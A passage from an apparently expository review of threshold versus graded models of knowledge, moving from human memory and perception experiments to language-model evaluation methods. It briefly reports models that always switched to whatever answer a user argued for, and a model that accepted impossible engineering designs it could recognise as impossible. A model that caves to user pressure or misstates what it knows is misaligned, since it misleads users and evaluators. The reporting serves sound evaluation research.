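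McAdoo and colleagues concluded that people use graded information when the new words are confusing and all-or-none information when that is good enough. But the first experiment was also harder, so difficulty alone might explain the change. They also suggest that people use the confidence scale less carefully when the new words are unconnected to the studied ones. If so, equal ratings may reflect how people fill in the scale more than how their memory works. Someone with a graded memory who rates every miss carelessly would look all-or-none on this test, so finding a difference in ratings between weak and strong words is more informative than finding none.

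### Colours held in mind for a second

The same dispute runs through research on visual working memory, which holds what a person has just seen. A popular theory gives this memory a fixed number of slots, each of which holds one object. An object without a slot leaves nothing behind. Rouder, Morey and colleagues (2008), in *An assessment of fixed-capacity models of visual working memory*, found straight ROCs with a slope of 1, as a version of the high-threshold model predicts. Researchers who accept the theory often estimate the number of slots with

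$$K=N(H-F)$$

where *N* is the number of objects in the display.

In 2022, Williams, Robinson and colleagues challenged both the theory and the formula in *You Cannot “Count” How Many Items People Remember in Visual Working Memory*. In their first experiment, 67 students saw one, three or six coloured circles for half a second. A second later, one circle reappeared in either its old colour or the opposite one, and the students judged whether it was the same and rated their confidence. The ROCs were curved, and the equal-variance Gaussian model fit the data much better than the threshold model at every display size, with the same number of adjustable parameters.

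These curves came from ratings, so an all-or-none memory with scattered ratings might have produced them. Williams and colleagues reply that the students hardly scattered their ratings when there was only one circle, giving nearly all of them at the highest confidence. A defender of the all-or-none account would have to explain why people who remember a colour perfectly start giving it low ratings only when the display gets crowded. High-confidence errors also rose from 0.7% with one circle to 12.1% with six. This would be expected if memory is graded, because weaker evidence overlaps more with noise.

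Their second experiment used no ratings and showed eight colours, a display size at which people are usually reluctant to answer "same". One group of 50 got ordinary instructions. Another 50 were also advised, after any block in which they had more misses than false alarms, to answer "different" only when very sure. If memory has slots, this advice should change only the guesses and leave *K* unchanged. But *K* was 29% higher in the group with the advice, while *d′* was only 1% higher. Advice about guessing is unlikely to have given people more slots, so the *K* calculated by the slot formula must depend on criterion as well as memory.

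Williams and colleagues excluded 41 of their 141 participants under rules set in advance, mostly meant to remove people performing close to chance. With everyone included, *K* rose by 16% and *d′* fell by 5%. The direction is the same but the evidence is weaker. They replicated the main result in a third experiment with six colours and a visual mask that erased any lingering image.

But the low-threshold model can produce a similar result. With the values in this section's first table, a criterion shift that raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 30% also raises the hit rate from 50% to 79%. That increases *K* by 24% and *d′* by only 5%. This model also allows confident errors, since items without a signal sometimes cross the threshold. So the experiments are strong evidence against slots that hold either a perfect memory or nothing, but weaker evidence against two noisy states. For simpler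 tasks in perception, *The psychophysics of visual search* describes high-threshold theory as largely discredited.

### Language models' confidence in their own answers

An evaluator can use the probability a language model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) of its answer as a signal of the model's confidence. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, March 2026) used the average log-probability per token as the evidence variable for three small models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. A correct answer with confidence above a given boundary counted as a "hit", and a wrong answer above the same boundary counted as a "false alarm".

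Cacioli examined the shape of these ROCs by plotting *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*). If the evidence is normally distributed for both correct and wrong answers, this z-ROC is a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation for wrong answers divided by the standard deviation for correct ones. The slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, so confidence seemed to vary more among correct answers than among wrong ones. Studies of human recognition memory typically find a slope of about 0.8.

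#### Temperature and the criterion

Cacioli also tested whether temperature works like a criterion and found that it does more than move the criterion. Between temperatures of 0.1 and 2.0, the criterion moved, but the area under the ROC also grew by 0.07 to 0.15. A pure change of criterion would have left the area unchanged. The area grew even though temperature changes how a model turns its internal scores into choices without changing the scores for a given text.

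This is because temperature also changes the answer. In a human experiment, the participant judges the same picture or word whatever the criterion, but a language model at a higher temperature may write a different answer, and the confidence score is then for that answer. Accuracy fell, in one case from 59% to 34%, while the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved further apart, so the larger area didn't reflect better knowledge. An evaluator therefore can't trace a proper ROC by raising the temperature.

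Cacioli also tried prompts that told the models to be liberal or conservative, but these did not shift the criterion gradually either. The conservative prompt made the two instruction-tuned models refuse 8% to 11% of the questions and slightly lowered their sensitivity.

#### Grading errors and unstable slopes

An automated grader marked the answers by comparing them with lists of accepted answers. When people checked 1,200 of its decisions, they found that it had accepted 1.3% of the wrong answers and rejected 30.1% of the correct ones, often because the correct answer was inside a longer sentence. Cacioli argued at first that this lowered scores equally in all conditions. The companion study, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), found otherwise after adding a fourth model, Gemma-2-9B. The grader had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. With better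 grading, Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its confidence signal dropped from the most informative of the four to the third most informative. People still judged 18% of the answers that the new grader rejected to be correct.

The slopes also changed, but mostly for another reason. These are the values at a temperature of 1 on TriviaQA, the larger of the two question sets.

| Language model | Slope in the March study | Companion study, old grading | Companion study, new grading |
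|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.78 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

The first two columns come from the same answers with the same grading, so the difference between them must come from the analysis. The March study divided the log-probabilities into 20 bins of equal width, and the companion study used eight bins with equal numbers of answers. If the evidence were normally distributed, the placement of the bins wouldn't affect the slope beyond sampling error. For the base model, the placement seems to determine whether correct or wrong answers look more variable. (A different fitting method in the March study had already given a slope of 1.17 for that model.) The slopes are therefore a poor guide to the shape of the underlying evidence.

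The temperature result also now looks less general. The companion study found that the amount of information in the confidence signal barely changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 for three of the four models. Only the base Llama model's confidence became clearly more informative.

#### Confidence is not the knowledge behind it

Even perfectly stable slopes would not show whether a model's knowledge is all-or-none, because these ROCs show how well confidence sorts a model's right answers from its wrong ones. If a model either knows a fact or doesn't, but its log-probabilities vary with the wording of the answer, the ROC will still be a smooth curve because the confidence is graded. Conversely, graded knowledge can give an ROC with a few sharp corners when the model states its confidence in words, because the ratings may cluster on a few values. As Cacioli notes, Dai found that more than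 78% of such ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on just three round numbers. The questions also involve no yes-no decision, so there is no separate measure of sensitivity to compare with the confidence signal.

Log-probability is also partly a measure of fluency. Cacioli had the models score the correct answer to each question and the wrong answer they had given. In most conditions, the correct answers scored no higher. When random wrong answers replaced the models' own, the correct answers scored 1.7 to 3.4 standard deviations higher. So the models had information about which answers were right, but their own wrong answers were so fluent that log-probability didn't reveal it.

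A slope below 1 is ambiguous in another way. Cacioli attributes it to differences in strength, with some correct answers firmly established and others at the edge of what the model knows. But suppose the model simply knows some facts and not others. It knows the fact behind a share λ of its correct answers, and these have evidence that is higher by μ. The rest are lucky guesses, with the same confidence as wrong answers. Then

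$$H=\lambda\,\Phi\big(\mu+z(F)\big)+(1-\lambda)F$$

With λ = 0.6 and μ = 2, the z-ROC is almost perfectly straight for false-alarm rates between 2% and 70%, with a slope of about 0.65. The spread of confidence is the same for known facts, guesses and wrong answers, so the slope falls below 1 only because correct answers mix known facts with guesses. An analyst who saw this line could not tell the mixture from a single graded strength with a wide spread.

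People can also make the opposite mistake and treat graded variation as all-or-none. *Variable Stimuli and Tests Generate Variable Confidence* examined a theory of human memory that combines graded familiarity with all-or-none recollection. When the strength of people's memory for colours varied from trial to trial, this variation wrongly counted as recollection under the theory.

### Yes-no decisions with a known amount of evidence

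Dong and colleagues used real yes-no decisions and calculated the evidence for each one by rule. Their 1,880 questions describe a physical situation and ask whether using a certain tool is wise. The state of the situation is a number *v*, with the goal at 0, and the tool moves it by some number of steps *m*. The evidence score is how much closer to the goal the tool brings it:

$$\Delta U=|v|-|v+m|$$

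A very dry room has *v* = −2. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2 there, so the answer is yes. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps scores −3, so the answer is no. In a dangerously wet room, both answers flip, so a model can't do well just by knowing what a humidifier is for.

For each of 44 openly available models, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the rate of yes answers:

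$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\Delta U-\tau)}}$$

The steepness *a* measures sensitivity, and τ, the score at which the curve crosses 50%, measures the criterion. Sensitivity mostly rose with model size within a family. For example, it was 0.34 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 0.58 for the 32-billion-parameter version.

The actual answers looked more like a step than this curve, because the models responded to the sign of the evidence and not its size. Among the 21 models with a well-determined criterion and reasoning switched off, 19 answered yes significantly more often at a score of 0 than at −1. The rates were flat on either side of that jump, and no model answered yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1. A simple step predicted new answers as well as the S-shaped curve did.

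A model with perfect graded information could give these same answers, even though they look like a detection threshold. The correct response depends only on whether the tool helps, so a model that knew exactly how much the tool helped would have no reason to answer yes more often at +3 than at +1. The questions also describe the size of a problem only with words such as "slightly" and "very", and the model has to infer the strength of the tool. The yes-rates are averages over questions, so the typical model's rate of about 50% on helpful actions doesn't show whether its answer to any one question varied.

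The criterion measurements are more useful for interpreting pass-fail scores. Of the 21 models, 18 were too reluctant to answer yes. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria on opposite sides of the correct boundary, at +2.18 and −1.10. Dong and colleagues also reversed the question for 16 models, asking for instance whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. For 4 of these models, the reluctance was almost entirely a preference for the word "no". The other 12 were reluctant to act under either wording.

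Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion without changing sensitivity much, which Cacioli's prompts had failed to do. They found a direction in a model's internal activations that separated its yes answers from its no answers, and pushed the activations along it. They then trained an unaltered copy of the model to imitate the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, this moved τ from +2.33 to −2.11, with no significant change in sensitivity, and raised accuracy from 60% to 64%. On five other benchmarks, the area under the ROC calculated from the models' answer probabilities changed by at most 0.02. After such a change, a model can pass items it used to fail without getting any better at telling the two kinds of item apart.

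Pushing the activations by different amounts could also provide the missing ROC for language models, in which the criterion moves while the questions stay the same. The results so far can't show its shape because, on When2Call, Dong and colleagues kept only the settings that left *d′* within 25% of its starting value. If the true ROC were a straight line, *d′* would change along it, and this rule would discard the settings that could show this.

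## Second choices and rankings

When a test-taker picks a wrong option, the grader normally just records a fail. Asking for a second choice reveals more, because someone who was close to the right answer should do better on it than someone who had no idea. In 1961, Swets, Tanner and Birdsall used second choices to test the high-threshold model on human vision. *Contrast discrimination* (Solomon, 2007) describes their experiment. A target appeared in one of four time intervals, and observers named the interval they thought most likely to have contained it, then their second choice. The method needs neither confidence ratings nor a moving criterion, which caused most of the problems in the dispute over ROCs.

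### Predictions for four options

Suppose first that the test-taker either knows the answer, with probability *d*, or guesses among all four options. Every wrong first choice must then be a guess, made with no information about the answer. Three options remain, and the second choice is another guess:

$$P(\text{first right})=d+\frac{1-d}{4},\qquad P(\text{second right}\mid\text{first wrong})=\frac{1}{3}$$

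The second figure doesn't depend on *d*, so a test-taker who gets 95% of first choices right should still get only a third of second choices right.

Now suppose that each option has a strength, and that the test-taker picks options in proportion to their strengths. If the right option has strength *v* and each wrong one has strength 1, then

$$P(\text{first right})=\frac{v}{v+3},\qquad P(\text{second right}\mid\text{first wrong})=\frac{v}{v+2}$$

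With *v* = 3, the first choice is right 50% of the time. When it is wrong, the second choice is right 60% of the time, because one wrong option has been removed and the right option is as strong as before.

The 60% figure depends on Luce's choice axiom, the assumption that removing an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged. In the equal-variance Gaussian model, a test-taker who gets 50% of first choices right gets about 51% of second choices right. If the evidence varies more when a signal is present, the figure is lower. The prediction therefore depends on the version of the graded account, but in these versions it is clearly above a third.

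### All-or-none knowledge that beats one third

Second choices that are correct more than a third of the time rule out the simple know-or-guess account, but other all-or-none accounts can produce them. In the low-threshold model, wrong options sometimes cross the threshold too. When the right option and a wrong one have both crossed, the test-taker may pick the wrong one first. The right one is then the obvious second choice because it is also above the threshold.

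Test-takers may also know that one option is wrong. Suppose someone knows the answer to a quarter of the questions and, on the rest, can rule out only one wrong option and guesses among the other three. Their first choice is then right 25% + 75%/3 = 50% of the time. When it is wrong, two of those three options remain, so their second choice is right half the time.

In the table, every test-taker gets half of the first choices right. For the low-threshold model, the right option crosses the threshold 54% of the time and each wrong option 15%.

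| Account | Second choice right, after one error | Third choice right, after two errors |
|---|---|---|
| Knows or guesses | 33% | 50% |
| Knows, or rules out one option | 50% | 100% |
| Low threshold | 44% | 52% |
| Strengths of 3, 1, 1 and 1 | 60% | 75% |
| Gaussian, equal variance | 51% | 64% |

The second choice hardly distinguishes the Gaussian test-taker from the one who rules out an option, but the third does so easily, because someone who has ruled out one option and then picked two wrong ones has only the right answer left.

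### People's second choices

Swets, Tanner and Birdsall found that second choices were better than chance, though not as good as the equal-variance model predicts. They proposed that the standard deviation of the evidence grows by about a quarter of a unit for each unit the signal adds to its mean. When 50% of first choices are correct, this lowers the expected second-choice accuracy from 51% to roughly 45%. They also built a low-threshold model, and Solomon found that it fit their data only slightly worse than the graded models did.

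Later experiments disagreed. Yellott and Curnow (1967), in *Second choices in a visual span of apprehension task*, flashed a grid of 16 letters at four people for between 3 and 7 milliseconds. Each grid contained exactly one S, T or U, and the viewer had to say which. After an error, the viewer chose again from the other two letters. Second choices were right 53%, 53%, 54% and 51% of the time, against a chance level of 50%, and none of the four people differed significantly from chance. (All four were above 50%, and over their roughly 2,400 second choices combined, chance alone would rarely give a surplus this large. But the equal-variance Gaussian model predicts about 61%, so any partial information was slight.)

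Results differ when people can recognise parts of the answer separately. Yellott and Curnow note that Bricker and Chapanis found in 1960 that people's second and even later guesses at briefly flashed words were better than chance. Bricker and Chapanis suggested that people recognised some of the letters and used them to narrow down the word. In that case, second guesses at the word would be better than chance even if recognition of each letter were all-or-none.

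Touch looks more graded. In *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory*, five people tried to identify which of three intervals contained a faint stimulus. Their first choice was right 78% of the time. When it was wrong, their second choice was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Solomon repeated the visual test with four places where striped patches could flash at the same time. In one condition, only one place had a patch, and observers had to detect it. Two of the three observers gave results close to those of 1961. The third, Solomon himself, made second choices that fit a high threshold. In the other condition, all four patches were plainly visible and observers had to find the one with the highest contrast. Second choices were then more accurate, and Solomon's own no longer looked all-or-none. This suggests that people see visible contrasts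 in degrees, but it doesn't settle whether faint patches have to cross a threshold. Solomon also considers that he may have picked his second choices at random when the patches were faint, so second choices at chance don't necessarily mean that the observer had no information.

### Ranking studied and unstudied words

Kellen and Klauer's ranking experiments of 2014 compared weak and strong memories instead of comparing second choices with chance. Kellen, Erdfelder and colleagues (2016), in *The ignored alternative*, give the details. Forty-five people studied words either once or three times. They then saw one studied word among two or three new ones and ranked the words from most to least likely to have been on the list. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the chances that the studied word comes first and second, the quantity of interest is

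$$c_2=\frac{R_2}{1-R_1}$$

*c*₂ is the chance that the studied word comes second when it hasn't come first, which is the same as the accuracy of a second choice after an error. A high-threshold model predicts that *c*₂ is the same for weak and strong words, just as it predicts no difference in confidence for missed words. The prediction holds even if people can sometimes tell for certain that a new word is new, because this raises *c*₂ equally for both. The comparison therefore closes one of the two loopholes in the original test. In both experiments, *c*₂ was higher for strong words, as graded memory predicts.

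The ranking results do not rule out the low-threshold model. With more study, a larger share of the errors come from cases where both the studied word and a new one crossed the threshold, and in those cases the studied word tends to be ranked second. With the median parameter values that Kellen and colleagues estimated for the four-word experiment, the low-threshold model gives a *c*₂ of 37% for weak words and 45% for strong ones. The Gaussian model gives 37% and 46%, so unsurprisingly the two models fit the ranking data about equally well.

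A *c*₂ below chance could distinguish the two models. The low-threshold model can't produce one, because in that model a studied word that misses first place is always at least as likely to come second as third. The Gaussian model can if evidence for studied words varies much more than evidence for new ones, since studied words then tend to come either first or last. McAdoo and colleagues report that when McAdoo and Gronlund repeated the ranking test with faces in 2016, *c*₂ was below chance for 43% of participants in one experiment and 27% in the other. The low-threshold model still fit at least half of the participants better in each experiment. The percentages are not decisive, because with a limited number of errors per person, some people will fall below chance by luck.

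The broadest test favours graded memory. In *Testing the foundations of signal detection theory in recognition memory*, Kellen, Winiger and colleagues (2021) derived testable consequences from five properties of signal detection models, including the absence of a threshold, and tested each against experimental data. They concluded that the results give these models a strong empirical foundation.

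They also used the connection between ranking and yes-no judgments to reconstruct ROCs. If the evidence for each option varies independently, the chance that the right option beats *k* wrong ones is

$$\int_0^1(1-F)^k\,dH$$

where *H* is the hit rate at false-alarm rate *F*. For *k* = 1, this is the area under the ROC. Results for larger *k* add information about its shape, without any confidence ratings.

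### Language models told that they were wrong

Experiments on language models have come close to the second-choice test, but they usually add pressure to change the answer. Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, gave two physics problems to eight OpenAI models, some at several levels of reasoning effort. They wrote a first answer into the chat history as if the model had given it, then added a user message arguing for a different option. They tested every pair of options in both orders.

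On a five-option problem about a diagram, GPT-5-nano at high effort was right 32.5% of the time when asked directly. After the rebuttals, it was right exactly 20% of the time, because it always switched to whichever option the user argued for, so its second answers couldn't be used to tell what it knew. They also differ from classical second choices, which follow a real error. The supposed error here was planted and was sometimes the right answer.

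The other problem asked for the speed of a basketball at the bottom of a ramp and had three options. GPT-5-mini at minimal effort chose the crudest solution in all 40 direct attempts. After a dispute, it gave the best solution two thirds of the time and never the crudest. The best solution appeared in four of the six pairs, so the model chose it every time it was mentioned. The 40 direct failures therefore did not show that the model was unable to tell the solutions apart. But the planted messages contained worked answers, so the model may have recognised a better argument without having any partial knowledge beforehand.

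*Check The Scoreboard (2026)* comes closer to the classical test. It compares ways of scoring 31 models on multiple-choice questions. In one of them, the model answers until it is correct. After each error, the prompt lists its earlier wrong choices without arguing for any other option. On a four-option question, the model earns 1 point for a correct first answer, 2/3 for a second, 1/3 for a third and nothing for a fourth. A model that knows or guesses would earn an average of 1/3 after a wrong first answer. If its first-choice accuracy is *A*, its expected score is

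$$A+\frac{1-A}{3}$$

The table applies this formula to the published results on MMLU.

| Model | First-choice accuracy | Know-or-guess prediction | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86.2% | 90.8% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 92.0% | 93.9% |
| Command R | 66.7% | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 87.4% | 91.6% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.7% | 91.1% | 83.0% |

Fourteen of the 31 models beat the prediction. The shortfalls aren't evidence for all-or-none knowledge, because the rejected option stayed on the list and a model could repeat it. GPT-5 Nano was among the models that changed their answers least often on the other two benchmarks. The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also shows how rough the comparison is. A correct first answer earns full marks, so within one run the score can't be lower than first-choice accuracy. But the two figures come from separate runs with different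 prompts, and here that difference mattered more than the effect being measured.

On SuperGPQA, a harder benchmark with more options per question, some models beat the prediction by much more. A know-or-guess model recovers less than half of the marks it would lose by being wrong the first time, however many options there are. GPT-4.1 recovered about two thirds, rising from 39% to 81%, and GPT-5.2 did slightly better.

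That is good evidence against pure guessing after an error, but slips could explain part of it. An observer's second choice draws on the same glimpse as the first, while a language model can work through the problem again. Suppose a model can do 60% of the items, slips on a tenth of those, and guesses among four options on the other 40%. If it slips at the same rate on its second try, 43% of its second choices will be right, even though each capability is all-or-none. Faulty items also raise the share of correct second choices. On the MMLU question that lists the same fallacy under its English and Latin names, a model that chose the Latin name first would almost certainly pass on its second try.

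#### Crossing out wrong options

*Check The Scoreboard* also includes elimination scoring, in which the model crosses out every option it thinks is wrong. Its score is the share of wrong options it crosses out, or zero if it crosses out the right one. A model with partial knowledge could score higher this way than by picking one answer, but almost none did on MMLU. Llama 3.1 70B picked the right answer 75% of the time but scored only 14% by elimination, and the Llama models were generally reluctant to cross options out. That reluctance works like a strict criterion and reveals little about what the models know.

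A higher score by elimination than by picking doesn't necessarily show partial knowledge either. On SuperGPQA, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 58% by elimination and 43% by picking. But on a ten-option question, a model that crosses out five options at random earns 28% on average, compared with 10% for picking one at random. To show partial knowledge, an evaluator would have to compare the elimination score with that of a model crossing out the same number of options at random.

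### A cleaner test for language models

An evaluator can remove most of these problems by never telling the model that it was wrong. The evaluator first asks each question many times, each time in a fresh context with the options shuffled, and records which option the model picks. If the model picks a wrong option, the evaluator asks again in another fresh context, with that option removed and the other three shuffled. The model then has no earlier answer to defend and no user to please, and it can't repeat its error. If it has no information about the remaining options, shuffling makes it right a third of the time, even if it prefers some positions.

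The most informative items are those on which the model keeps picking the same wrong option. If the model usually passes an item, an error is probably a slip, and another attempt with the full list would show that as well as removing the wrong option would. If instead the right answer has strength 3, a tempting wrong answer has strength 100, and the other two options each have strength 1, the model will pass 3% of the time with the full list and 60% of the time without the tempting option. With about 60 independent items of this kind, an evaluator would have an 80% chance of distinguishing a second-choice accuracy of 51% from one of 33%.

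No published study seems to have run this test on a language model. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) reports the closest experiment, on decision models, which return a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. Munot took questions with several correct options, removed the one the model had given the highest probability, and sent the shortened list as a new request. The next correct option's average probability rose from 11–19% to 53–71%, depending on the model and dataset. An option can therefore look almost rejected only because a stronger one is on the list. But the removed option was correct, so the experiment doesn't show what a model knows when its first choice is wrong.

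Munot also compared the new probabilities with those that Luce's axiom predicts. Where the remaining options had held at least 10% of the probability, the averages differed from the prediction by 1 to 13 percentage points. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested the axiom more directly by adding options. In the decision model Jev, one extra option typically changed the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. In a small Qwen model that saw all the options in its prompt, the factor was between 2 and 3. So the exact figure of 60% is a poor benchmark for language models, and changing the list of options can itself change the answer. As a control, the evaluator should also remove a wrong option that the model rarely picks.

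If second choices are still correct more than a third of the time, the evaluator can remove the second wrong answer too and look at the third choice, which would reveal a model that had only ruled out one option. The evaluator could also use Kellen and Klauer's comparison by showing the same photograph at two levels of blur, with the same question and options, and checking whether second choices after an error are correct more often for the sharper version. If they aren't, whatever raises their accuracy above a third probably doesn't come from the photograph.

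## Experiments that vary difficulty in small steps

An evaluator can keep a task the same, vary one measurable property, such as the length of a list, the size of an error or the number of steps, and plot a model's success rate against it. Showing a model the same photograph at two levels of blur gives two points on such a curve, and using many levels shows the whole curve. The property on the horizontal axis can be measured directly, whereas the ability scale of an item response curve has to be estimated from the results of many models.

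If success stays near 100% up to some length and near 0% beyond it, the curve is a step. The all-or-none account predicts a step for each model, though the length at which it comes can differ between models. If the curve slopes instead, the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails over a range of lengths. A graded capability would produce a slope, but so would a sharp limit that changes from one attempt to the next. Pass-fail data can't separate these two explanations, because the chance that a changing limit lies beyond a given length also falls smoothly as length increases. A floor is a success rate that levels off above zero however hard the items get, usually because of guessing. Slips keep success below 100% even on easy items.

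How steep a slope looks depends on the unit, just as the steepness of an item response curve depends on the ability scale, although a perfect step is a step in any unit. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count repeated letters. GPT-5's success fell from 80% to 20% between 98 and 107 letters, and Claude Fable 5's between 313 and 345. GPT-5's fall was more than three times as steep when measured in letters, but the two were about equal when measured as a share of the length at which each model began to fail (9% and 10%).

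### Ten steps that average into a slope

Suppose a model sorts lists of words into alphabetical order in ten languages. In each language it succeeds every time up to a certain length and never beyond it. The longest lists it can sort have 8, 12, 14, 17, 19, 21, 24, 28, 34 and 48 words. An evaluator who mixes the languages together gets these results:

| Words in the list | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 30 | 40 |
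|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Smooth curve | 91% | 81% | 68% | 50% | 30% | 21% | 9% |

The smooth curve is 1/(1 + (*L*/20)^3.3), where *L* is the number of words. It fits the averages to within 2 percentage points, even though the model's success doesn't decline gradually in any language. At 20 words, the model always succeeds in five languages and always fails in the other five. The evaluator could discover this by plotting each language separately or giving the model the same list several times.

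### Counting identical letters

Dai and Fan gave 205 models strings such as "a, a, a" and asked how many letters each string contained. They tried each length once, starting from 1, and accepted only the exact number. They tested some models both with and without reasoning, making 296 measurements in all.

To find each model's limit, they fitted one success rate to the shorter strings and another to the longer ones, requiring the first to be above one half and the second below it. Suppose a model passes a share *r* of the first *k* lengths and a share *s* of the remaining *m*. The log-likelihood of a boundary after length *k* is

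$$k\,\big[r\ln r+(1-r)\ln(1-r)\big]+m\,\big[s\ln s+(1-s)\ln(1-s)\big]$$

The limit is the boundary with the highest likelihood, and it counts only if its log-likelihood exceeds that of a single success rate by more than ln(*k* + *m*). The median limit was 50 letters and the highest was 627.

This fit can't show that success falls in a step, because it assumes one. Dai and Fan acknowledge this, and they also measured the width of the fall in ten models that they tested five more times around the limit. The median distance from 80% to 20% success was 26 letters, about a tenth of the limit. They had averaged each length with its five neighbours on either side, which would give even a perfect step a width of 7 letters, so GPT-5's width of 9 is hard to distinguish from a step. Claude Sonnet 5's width was 18, but its fitted limit varied between 89 and 100 across the five scans, and perfect steps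 at those limits would have given a width of 13. GPT-5.6 Sol's width was 41, and perfect steps at its five fitted limits would have given only 11. These widths are rough because each length had only five attempts, but counting seems close to all-or-none in some models and gradual in at least one.

Guessing is an unlikely explanation for long runs of correct answers. If a model has lost count and guesses correctly with probability *q* at each length, independently, its chance of being right at more than half of the first *k* lengths is at most

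$$\big(4q(1-q)\big)^{k/2}$$

A model that could narrow the answer down to four numbers would have *q* = ¼, and its chance of appearing to count up to 49 would be less than one in 1,000. The bound is much weaker for models with low limits. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached only 12 letters, where the same formula gives a bound of 18%.

In at least one model, a lot of information about the count still got through beyond the limit, so a sharp fall in the score does not necessarily mean the model has reached a detection threshold. Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors beyond the limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low. When Dai and Fan asked it for only the last digit, it was right in 233 of 240 attempts on strings of up to 479 letters, although its limit for the full number was 367. They also estimated the count from the internal activations of six open-weight models. In the early layers of five of them, this estimate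 kept rising beyond the limit, at 30% to 50% of its earlier rate. The pass-fail score drops to zero in these cases because only the exact number earns credit.

The limit also depended on the symbols. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could count to 428 in one of eleven versions of the task but only to 42 in another. If it always succeeded up to its limit in each version and always failed beyond it, mixing the eleven versions would give a success rate of 91% at 50 items, 45% at 100, 18% at 300 and 9% at 400. This gradual decline would come entirely from the differences between the limits.

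### Loads just beyond collapse

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, varied the size of an error instead of the length of a task. They wrote engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. In each problem, the stated load or speed was a known percentage above or below the point at which the beam would collapse or the disk would burst. Above that point, at least one of the requested quantities doesn't exist, so the correct response is "cannot solve". The problems below that point test whether a model rejects everything.

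Three of the twelve models did too well for their results to show a curve. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs, including some only 0.01% beyond the limit, and GPT-6-Astra rejected 69. None of the three rejected any of the 70 possible designs. If their success does fall off, it does so at errors smaller than those Yang and Wang tested.

In one set of beams, Fable 5.1 rejected none of the six designs that were 0.03% over the limit and all six that were 0.1% over. But when Yang and Wang pooled all their sets of beams, the rejection rate rose more gradually. The fitted slope was 1.96 logits per tenfold increase in the error, so each tenfold increase multiplied the odds of rejection by about seven, and the error has to grow about 170-fold for the rejection rate to rise from 10% to 90%. The slope for disks was 1.54. These two slopes were the only ones for any model that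 remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

Averaging may explain why the pooled slope is so gentle. In another set, Fable 5.1 accepted four of eight beams that were between 0.3% and 1% over the limit, well beyond the apparent step. The step is also uncertain because there were only six designs at each level. If the rejection rate rose smoothly from 10% to 90% over an eightfold increase in the error, centred between the two levels, the model would still reject none of the six designs at the lower level and all six at the higher level about 5% of the time.

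Even if the step is real, it may reflect the criterion the model applied rather than the smallest difference it could detect. When Yang and Wang asked Fable 5.1 only for the collapse load, its errors were smaller than the margins it let through. They suggest that it may have applied a tolerance, as an engineer might when the stated data could be rounded.

Opus 5 sometimes accepted impossible designs that it could recognise as impossible. In the main set, it rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams and accepted some that were 30% beyond collapse. Yang and Wang then gave it 40 new impossible designs. It accepted 21 when asked for a full solution, but rejected all 40 when asked only whether the load or speed could be reached, and it did not reject any possible designs. An evaluator who saw only the full solutions would have badly underestimated its ability to recognise an impossible design.

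### Nine models and six items

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) compared models instead of levels of difficulty. Six of its 23 items gave a formula for a quantity that rises with scale. Each model had to find the smallest whole number at which the quantity reached a target, and the size of the last increase before it did. Qwen3 14B passed all six items, while the other eight models passed none.

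Alpay and Alakkad attribute the jump to the scoring rule, which required both numbers to be correct. If a model gets each number right with probability *s*, independently, it passes with probability *s*². When *s* rises from 10% to 50%, the pass rate rises only from 1% to 25%, so most of its gain comes after *s* passes 50%. They also calculated a score that gave partial credit for one correct number, and report that it rose gradually across the models.

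Their own figures don't support this very well. Among the eight models that passed nothing, partial-credit scores ranged from 0 to 1 out of 6, while Qwen3 14B scored 6. So partial credit also jumped, from at most 17% to 100%. Requiring both numbers to be correct would lower 17% to about 3%, a small change compared with that jump.

Six items also give only a rough estimate of a model's success probability. A model with a 39% chance on each item would fail all six about 5% of the time, and a model with a 61% chance would pass all six just as often. The same method solves all six, so they probably provide less evidence than six independent items would. The models also differ in more than strength. Qwen3 14B can write out long reasoning before it answers, which the other eight were not built to do.

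Alpay and Alakkad left out the strongest models because they passed everything. The results therefore show a large difference between Qwen3 14B and eight other models on one kind of problem. To find out whether success rises gradually, they would need models of intermediate strength, or easier and harder versions of the same problem.

### Task length and METR's time horizon

The best-known experiment of this kind is METR's time horizon study, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR published the method in March 2025, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists Time Horizon 1.1 as the current version. That version has about 230 tasks, most of them in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, which take a skilled person anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model usually attempts each task several times.

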